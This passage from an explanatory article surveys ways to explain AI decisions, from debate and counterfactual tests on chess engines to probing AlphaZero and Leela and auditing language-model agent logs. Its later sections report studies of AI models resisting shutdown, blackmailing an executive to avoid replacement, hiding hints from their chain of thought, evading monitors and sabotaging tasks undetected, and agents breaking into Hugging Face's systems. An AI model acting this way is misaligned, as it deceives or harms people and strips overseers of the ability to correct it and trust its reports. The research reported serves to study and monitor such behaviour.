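This method assumes that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. Some of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano tried may not be. In the partly expanded ones they published, the largest disagreement over a final step was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win. How many useful arguments are stable enough is an open question.

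### Experiments with human judges

The newest results, from October 2026, are moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange written by an AI model, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

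| What people read | How the researchers counted answers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Individually | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate | Individually, with a related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One adviser arguing for one answer | Individually | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | By majority vote in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate | By vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

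The gains in the first row and in both voting rows were statistically significant. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had suggested voting as a remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve results further.

Even so, individual judges were wrong more than four times in ten after reading a debate. The debate group had started ten points below the group with a single adviser, so it had more mistakes to correct. Replacing people with AI judges gave mixed results. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

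Another experiment from the same month tested whether style can sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an opening that fixed an idea in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No trick had a significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the tricks might usually have a smaller effect. They helped the truthful side as well as the false one, but a program trained to win debates would learn to use them whichever side it argued.

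*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses judges' weaknesses by having the systems cooperate rather than compete. Together they reduce a disagreement to a few simple points that the judge can verify, so persuasion should matter less.

In early tests on reading comprehension, debate often did no better than simpler methods. But Carro and colleagues report that in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debate beat a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. A program's log could serve as such a text. Debaters could quote entries from it, and the judge could look up each quoted entry without reading the rest.

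### Chess players with lying advisers

LessWrong members used chess to test something close to debate. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weak player, Alex, played a computer with advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex's rating was roughly 800 to 900, the advisers' about 1500 to 1600, and the computer's perhaps 1200 to 1300. All four people discussed the moves in a group chat.

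Alex won, but he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray him later, but the computer's position collapsed first. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended putting the queen on d5. The liar invented a worry that it might get trapped there, and Alex played something else. An engine later showed that the worry was justified and that Zane's move would have been a mistake.

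Alex said he concentrated on judging the moves and didn't try to test the advisers. He found it much easier to compare suggestions than to think of good moves himself. This supports the idea behind debate, that judging is easier than playing, but only when the gap in skill is fairly small.

The gap in skill was wider in the second game, where the player was new to chess and his advisers were rated about 1900. Short of time, he took a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder, and he lost. Afterwards he correctly identified both liars. The advisers had found it hard to discuss anything beyond the next move or two with him, so they fell back on general principles, which the liars could use as convincingly as the honest adviser.

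Two games are too few to conclude much from, and confusion about chess notation also hurt the beginner. But a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises, also found that the gap in ability matters. The study compared four ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one, using ratings like those in chess. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but all four methods did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

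## Testing an explanation against the program

The judge of a debate hears only what the debaters choose to say. If the program still runs, there is a more direct way to check an explanation. Any explanation of a decision implies that the decision would have been different if something else had been different, so an engineer can change that thing and see what happens. This is a counterfactual test, and it has four steps:

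1. Write down what the explanation predicts, before running anything.
2. Change the thing that the explanation cites.
3. Run the program again and compare its decision with the prediction.
4. Change something that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and check that the decision stays the same.

### Two explanations of one move

In the small tree from earlier, Black's replies lead to scores of 3 or 5 after White's move A, 2 or 9 after B, and 6 or 1 after C. The program plays A. Suppose someone explains this by saying that a reply worth 2 refutes B. Since A guarantees White 3, the explanation predicts that the program will switch to B if the 2 is raised above 3, but not if it stays below 3. Raising it to 4 does make the program play B, and raising it to 2.5 doesn't.

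Suppose someone else says the program chose A because it is the steadiest move. A's two scores are 2 points apart, compared with 7 for B and 5 for C. This explanation also fits the choice, and it would sound to many people like a better reason. But the two explanations make different predictions.

| Change | Prediction from B's refutation | Prediction from steadiness | What the program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
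| The 2 becomes 4 | B | A | B |
| The 2 becomes 2.5 | A | A | A |
| The 5 becomes 20 | A | C | A |
| The 5 becomes 0 | A | A | B |

The first and third rows rule out steadiness as the explanation. Making A much less steady has no effect on the choice, and changing a score that barely affects steadiness reverses the choice.

The last row counts against both explanations, because A's value also depends on the 5. Raising the 5 to 20 didn't reveal this, so it helps to try both raising and lowering a supposedly irrelevant number.

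### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces the person who hears it. Steadiness was a plausible explanation but not a faithful one. A faithful explanation can still be of little use, for example, that a Monte Carlo program rejected a move because the move had fewer visits.

An unfaithful explanation leads to wrong predictions when someone changes the program's inputs or scores. A useless one passes those tests but doesn't help its reader predict what the program will do in the next position, so detecting it requires testing the reader. Asking readers whether they like an explanation doesn't reliably detect either failure. In the SameGame study, people rated a deliberately deceptive explanation well above accurate statistics.

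A faithful explanation can also fail a counterfactual test. If the reply to B that the program never examined were worth 1 instead of 9, the original log would be identical, and the reply worth 2 would still be the reason the program dropped B. But raising the 2 to 4 would no longer change the choice, because the program would then examine the other reply and find the 1. Similarly, lowering the payment of the customer with the reported card only exposed her to the theft rule. Before rejecting an explanation for failing the test, the tester should check the log of the altered run for a second reason that led to the same result.

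It can also be hard to change only one thing. An engineer can overwrite a single score in a chess program's search, but the program then works with a number that no real position produced. Moving a piece is more realistic, but it changes many scores at once. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a queen that shields its king from an attack. To find out whether the threat to the queen affected a program's decision, an engineer might move the queen to safety, but that would put the king in check.

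### How many runs

A program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances needs only one run for each change. Deep Blue could act differently in the same circumstances because the timing of its processors affected its search. Testing such a program starts with running it many times without changing anything.

Suppose an unaltered program plays f4 in 70% of runs and Bd1 in the other 30%. An engineer changes something, runs it once and gets Bd1. That is weak evidence that the change had an effect, because the unaltered program plays Bd1 in 30% of runs anyway. Three altered runs in a row that end in Bd1 are better evidence, since the unaltered program would do that only 2.7% of the time. Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. If the change lowers the share of f4 from 70% to 50%, the engineer needs about 90 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual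 5% significance level.

Showing that a change to the input doesn't affect a program's choice takes many runs too. If the program normally plays the same move every time, and still plays it in all 30 runs with the changed input, the change could still affect nearly one run in ten.

### When the log ends in a network's number

These tests can confirm that a program played A because of a score, but they don't explain where the score came from. Deep Blue's score was a sum over patterns that its designers had chosen. In many later programs, a neural network computes the score. These programs include DeepMind's AlphaZero (trained by playing against itself), Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design), and current versions of Stockfish.

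AlphaZero's network starts with 7,616 numbers that describe the current position and the seven before it. It passes them through 20 layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative totals with zero. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. One part of the network uses the last layer's activations to calculate the expected result of the game, another uses them to give each move a probability, and the search then uses both.

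A log could include every activation, which would add 327,680 numbers for each position. A typical new entry would record that activation 5,000 in layer 12 was 0.37 because the weighted sum of certain numbers in layer 11 came to 0.37. The log would then contain a complete derivation of the score, but no step in it would mean anything to a chess player.

Logging the training wouldn't help much either. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program adjusted its weights a million times, using 4,096 positions from its own games each time. Every adjustment brought the network's predictions closer to the results of those games and to the moves its search had preferred. If a particular weight is 0.013, the reason is that this value, together with all the others, made the predictions more accurate. No programmer chose the value, so there is no programmer's reason to log. The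 same explanation applies to every other weight.

Researchers who want to know more have to experiment on the network.

### Looking for chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know whether AlphaZero's network contains ideas that chess players would recognise. They used concepts that a computer can calculate from a position. They wrote 116 of these themselves and took others from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine with a handwritten evaluation function that scores features such as king safety, threats and piece mobility.

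For each concept and each layer, they fitted a probe, a simple formula for estimating the concept from the activations. They fitted it on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They penalised formulas that used many activations, to limit how much of the concept the probe could compute itself. As a check, they also fitted probes to the raw description of the board and to random numbers.

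They scored each probe for a numerical concept on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish 8's total score, probes scored above 0.75 after the tenth layer of a well-trained network, although AlphaZero was trained without Stockfish's formula or human games. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and became more accurate in later layers. The network therefore seems to calculate at least one move ahead without help from the search. Probes failed for some other concepts, especially ones about pawns.

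In the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for the capture because its search finishes such exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

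This is good evidence about the network as a whole but weak evidence about any single move. Even a probe that scores 0.75 has a typical error half as large as the normal variation between positions. Probes also measure only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues point out. The probe might be detecting something that usually accompanies king safety, or the network might represent king safety without using it to choose moves. A successful probe makes it more plausible that AlphaZero moved its king because the king was unsafe, but it doesn't test whether that explanation is faithful.

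### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people already had, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ones that people lack in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with a worse one it had rejected, looking for a weighted sum of activations that was higher at every step of the chosen line. They preferred sums that used as few activations as possible, and treated each sum as a candidate concept.

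The researchers kept only the candidate concepts they could teach to another program. For each concept, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts didn't seem specific to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones.

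They also ran a counterfactual test of the method, using strategic themes that people had already labelled. When they shifted the activations towards a theme, AlphaZero found that theme's solutions more often. The improvement was largest for the themes they had captured most accurately. A probe alone could not have shown this, because it does not change the network's choice.

Finally, they tried to teach the new concepts to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, give the scores:

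| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have improved by one puzzle. On those counts, the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No control group took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so the second set may have been easier. A correct answer also meant only that the grandmaster agreed with AlphaZero.

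The analysis of one puzzle gives more information about a single move than the scores do. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, while the grandmaster preferred 9.Be3. AlphaZero's bishop soon retreats to e3 anyway, but first it provokes Black into moving a pawn to h6. In one important line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Schut and colleagues found that White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't.

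This counterfactual test of the justification gives a player a definite reason to prefer 9.Bg5 to 9.Be3 and shows what that reason depends on. It doesn't show that AlphaZero's network responded to the pawn on h6, because the comparison is only about which side stands better.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested what a network responds to by changing its activations mid-run. They used the network from the chess engine Leela without the engine's search. The network reads a position once and gives every legal move a probability, yet it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They wanted to know whether it plays so well by recognising patterns or by working out future moves.

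Leela's network is convenient for this because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White wins by sacrificing a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until two plies later.

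The test, called activation patching, goes like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the right move.
2. Run it on an almost identical board, with one small change that makes a different move best.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. See how far the probability of the right move falls.

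The researchers chose changes to the board that had a large effect on Leela but hardly any on a weaker network, to test more than simple pattern recognition. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and the weaker network couldn't.

Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square of White's next move (h4 in the example) caused an average drop large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also replaced the activations for squares that their explanation treated as less important. The most influential of these squares in each puzzle caused an average drop equivalent to one from 50% to 37%.

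Researchers also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of White's next move back to the square of the current one. A single number controls this transfer. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting it to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same part to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted where White's next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

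Patching works on one position at a time, so it can support an explanation of a single move. In the knight puzzle, the activations for h4 affected the choice of the knight move, but one can't assume the same for another position without testing it. The researchers had selected puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and for most of them the transfer had a smaller effect than the one described above. They also don't know how the network performs the calculation.

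Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the mechanism depends on the type of puzzle, which is another reason to test each position. The part that carries information back matters most when the opponent captures on the square White has just moved to, as in the knight puzzle, and much less when all the moves go to different squares. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven plies into the sequence, though they were faint by then.

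Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines, and reports that disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. This comes closer to explaining why the network chose one move rather than another.

### Right moves that the network drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela does not always play the move its look-ahead favours in a tactical puzzle. They worked out which move the network would play if its later layers added nothing. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

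The look-ahead tests gave similar results when repeated on these puzzles. In one puzzle, a checkmate in two, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%. Setting the number that controls the transfer to zero reduced this to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore raised the probability of the right move in this position, but something else outweighed it.

Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play is responsible. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. To test their explanation, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then found the right move in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

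The test supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift also let the network solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer. The network had no earlier correct answer to restore in those cases, so the shift must do more than stop caution from overriding look-ahead. Most of these puzzles reward attacking play, and a more aggressive network might solve many of them whatever caused the original mistake. With the shift, the network also failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved, while solving 519 it had previously failed.

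The designers' purpose doesn't explain these mistakes. Leela learns by imitating the results of its own search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it preferred the right move in 99.4% of them. It would be wrong to explain one of the network's quiet moves by what its training rewards, or by the general finding that it looks ahead.

### Explaining everything, in principle

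Each of these experiments explains part of what a network does, and nobody knows how much they leave out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on a research programme that Paul Christiano devised, has proposed a much more demanding standard. As of 2026, it holds that everything a purely computational system does has an explanation that one could in principle find.

ARC means a system whose behaviour doesn't depend on data from the outside world. A chess network that learned only from its own games comes close. A language model depends heavily on such data, since it puts "Obama" after "Barack" only because people did so in the text it learned from.

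In ARC's chess example, a network is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent if it loses its queen. Anyone can estimate this figure by playing many games. ARC wants an explanation of how the network works that would let someone calculate the figure more accurately than by playing those games. The explanation should predict the result of a counterfactual test before anyone runs it.

ARC used to think it might have to accept some facts of this kind, such as the value of a queen, as regularities with no further explanation. But then someone could accept "this model tells the truth" in the same way and stop asking why it does. ARC also wants to predict behaviour too rare for practical testing to find, such as a program doing something terrible once in a billion decisions.

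ARC expects the explanation to be about as large as the network, so a person could not read it. A network of a trillion numbers would have an explanation of roughly a trillion numbers, which ARC expects to build while the network trains. Someone who asked about one chess move would get reliable answers to "what if" questions but might still be unable to put the reason for the move into words.

ARC is optimistic partly because it conjectures that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself, if one accepts arguments that fall short of proof. For example, nobody has proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, but mathematicians generally find a short informal argument for it convincing. A neural network is also a mathematical object, so the conjecture should apply to its behaviour too.

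A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts that this will work. Mathematicians have used informal arguments for centuries, but nobody has created a formal language for them, and ARC would need one that a computer could use. The researcher also worried that an automatic search for explanations would waste effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards good explanations might then be spent looking for Newton's theory, although the model never used it. The researcher said that people at ARC usually gave their full plan a 10–20% chance of success, and were still trying to explain a small network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

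In 2026 ARC replied that it no longer needs to decide which facts deserve an explanation, because it now aims to explain everything the network has learned. It accepts that this plan is more ambitious, and it can't yet explain how networks behave even in closed settings such as chess. But it says failure will at least be easier to recognise. If it can't explain a chess network, it will no longer be able to say that some of the network's behaviour has no explanation.

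## Explaining what a language-model agent did from its log

The log of a language-model agent is easier to read than a chess network's activations, because much of it is in ordinary language. It usually contains the agent's instructions, each tool call the agent made and what the tool returned. It often includes the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. For the agent that refunded a customer who had only asked about a late parcel, past refunds with high scores might appear in the chain of thought just before the tool call that sends the money.

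Deep Blue's log contained only moves and scores, but an agent's log includes written reasons, and many researchers accept these as the explanation for what the agent did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems. But a sentence about past refunds is a faithful explanation of the refund only if that sentence helped produce the refund.

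### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for this by adding a cause they know about and checking whether the model mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. They count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

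In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models' chains of thought mention the hints they use. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation isn't evidence that it is complete. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

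Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

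A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that short answers omit most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a company that logs only what its agent told the customer will lose most of these mentions.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar failures on ordinary test questions. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, giving a different argument each time. It probably produced at least one of those arguments to fit an answer it had already reached.

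In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, argued that people draw too strong a conclusion from such results. METR asked whether the chain of thought contains enough for developers to monitor a model in practice, not whether it contains everything. It compared the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can take a professor's advice without writing anything down, but it may need the scratchpad for a task with many steps, and those steps then appear in the log.

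*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a later replication that included GPT-5.5, supports this. Every model it tested followed simple hints without saying so. Two of the models did this 3 percentage points more often than they would have picked the hinted answer anyway, and GPT-5.5 did it 38 points more often. When the hints took complex reasoning to use, the rate fell almost to the level without a hint. This is good evidence that models can't easily use such hints without mentioning them, but weaker evidence that they are open about complex reasoning in general, because they mostly didn't use the complex hints.

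Someone reading an agent's log can therefore trust the chain of thought more when an action needed a long plan than when it was a quick choice, as the refund was.

### Removing a reason and letting the model continue

A hint test shows what a chain of thought omits. To test whether a stated reason had any effect, researchers cut off the text just before it, let the model continue many times, and compare the results. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used this method to find the sentences that steer the rest of the reasoning. It could distinguish sentences that set a plan from those that carry out a calculation the plan had already determined.

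*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a scenario in which an agent learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Their chains of thought often include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like confessions of motive.

The researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and resampled 100 times from each sentence. A point they removed often reappeared a few sentences later, and with only one removal, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. So they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole chain, and then looked at the model's decision.

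Statements about survival disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, fewer than for any other type. Removing them changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no change. For a choice between two equally likely actions, 0.003 would be a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that proposed a plan, such as sending the executive an email about the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations than to causes.

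This is evidence against treating such a sentence as the explanation. It doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the experiment removes words, and a tendency learned in training could affect the choice without them.

The study also found that editing a chain of thought by hand can mislead people about which reasons mattered. Handwritten sentences that raised doubts or ethical concerns hardly changed how often models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point changed it far more, and some eliminated blackmail. Models often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit their own reasoning. An engineer who inserts a sentence and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the reason it gives was irrelevant, because the sentence may just have been out of place.

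Macar and colleagues then returned to hints that a model uses without mentioning. They took 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion had swayed a model, and one chain of thought for each that never mentioned the professor. They gave the model each question without the hint, added the first sentence of the chain, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish 100 times at each point. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually along the chain. The model had made many small choices that favoured the hint, such as which facts to recall. It also wrote "Wait", which it often does when it starts to reconsider, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

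The hint does not take effect at any single sentence in such a log, and each sentence looks reasonable by itself. The same can happen in decisions that affect people. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants with identical CVs but different names. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in this task, but the name changed which points about the CV the model raised, and those points affected its decision.

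### How far people can monitor GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the same day that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

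OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Such tests show what the model can leave out when asked, rather than what it leaves out when it processes a refund. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's longer technical account, as reporting a decrease in monitorability on the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "substantial decrease". If the decrease also appears when nobody has told the model to hide anything, ordinary Astra logs explain less than Sol's did.

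OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Future models may make this need more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes the next word. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until models reason without writing any of it down.

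### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Even when every entry in a log is accurate, the reader has to find the one that mattered. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how hard this is in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*. They collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems and annotated 184 failures. For each failure, three experts identified the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

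The experts spent 84 hours on the annotation, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first judgments. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, an expert had to visit the same sites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

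Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are averages over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
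|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step at fault did only slightly better than guessing. Reading the whole log at once helped the model identify the agent to blame, but made it worse than random guessing at finding the step. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and on logs with 93 to 130 steps, every method found the right step very rarely, if at all. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

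A nearly right answer can still save time. When the model read whole logs from a carefully designed system of five agents, it came within five steps of the error 43% of the time. All three methods also identified which agent in that system caused the most failures overall, which helps an engineer decide what to fix but doesn't help explain a single failure.

The experts' answers are less reliable than the table suggests. The definition of a decisive error requires a counterfactual test, but the experts reached their answers by reading and discussing the logs, without rerunning the systems. The definition also allows later steps to change in response to the correction. If those changes can include fixing later mistakes, a minor error early in the log could count as decisive, so the answers depend heavily on the experts' judgment of which mistakes were serious.

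All the models in this study are now old. Researchers have since proposed other methods, such as RAFFLES (2025), which *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites, so these percentages may not reflect the current state of the art.

### Why some models resisted shutdown

An agent's motives are harder to establish than its mistakes, because several motives can fit the same actions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The models were solving maths problems when a message warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Many people saw the sabotage as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

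In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions caused the behaviour. The user had asked the model to finish the maths problems, and a shutdown would prevent that. They changed the set-up in ways that should separate this explanation from self-preservation, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

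| Version | Prediction if the model wants to survive | Prediction if it wants to finish its task | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | Resists | Resists | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | Resists | Unclear | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it matters more than the task | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | Resists more | Complies | 100% |
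| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | Resists | Complies | 100% |

The last three rows are consistent with a wish to finish the task but not with a strong wish to survive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in those three versions, over 500 runs each. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, though this estimate applies only to the exact wording used.

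Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Most of the alternatives were harmless, such as submitting its answers early or saving its work. In the second version, though, Gemini tried to disable the shutdown in some runs.

The researchers based their explanation on the model's chains of thought. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, it had written that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Another copy of Gemini found that second remark in 33% of the non-compliant runs in the first version and 89% in the second, and people checked a sample of its judgments. The researchers used these passages to decide what to test. The tests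 changed the instructions rather than the reasoning, so the result doesn't depend on the chain of thought being faithful.

Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without ending it. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, its most forceful wording told the model to put allowing shutdown above any other instruction, and OpenAI's reasoning models still sometimes resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. Their version also told the model to keep asking for problems, because the model had sometimes assumed that accepting a shutdown meant stopping work. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system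 prompt, the part of the input where developers set general rules, than when it was in the user's message.

In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader argued that people worried about AI systems resisting shutdown should expect this result. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't finish its work otherwise. An explicit order may outweigh that reason without removing it, and nobody can write an order in advance for every harmful shortcut. Nanda replied that he was more concerned about a drive that persists across tasks than about one that comes from the current task. If a goal comes from the instructions, a developer can change them.

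The experiment can't settle that disagreement. A model that was confused about its orders and a model that understood them but put its task first would both comply in the last three rows. The passages about a puzzle support the confusion explanation, though another reader pointed out that an instruction to allow a shutdown isn't very ambiguous. Rajamanoharan and Nanda claim only that too many things affect behaviour in this set-up for it to provide much evidence about self-preservation. They allow that a mild preference for survival may exist, and that resistance could return in a different version.

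### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the tasks. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents were trying to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

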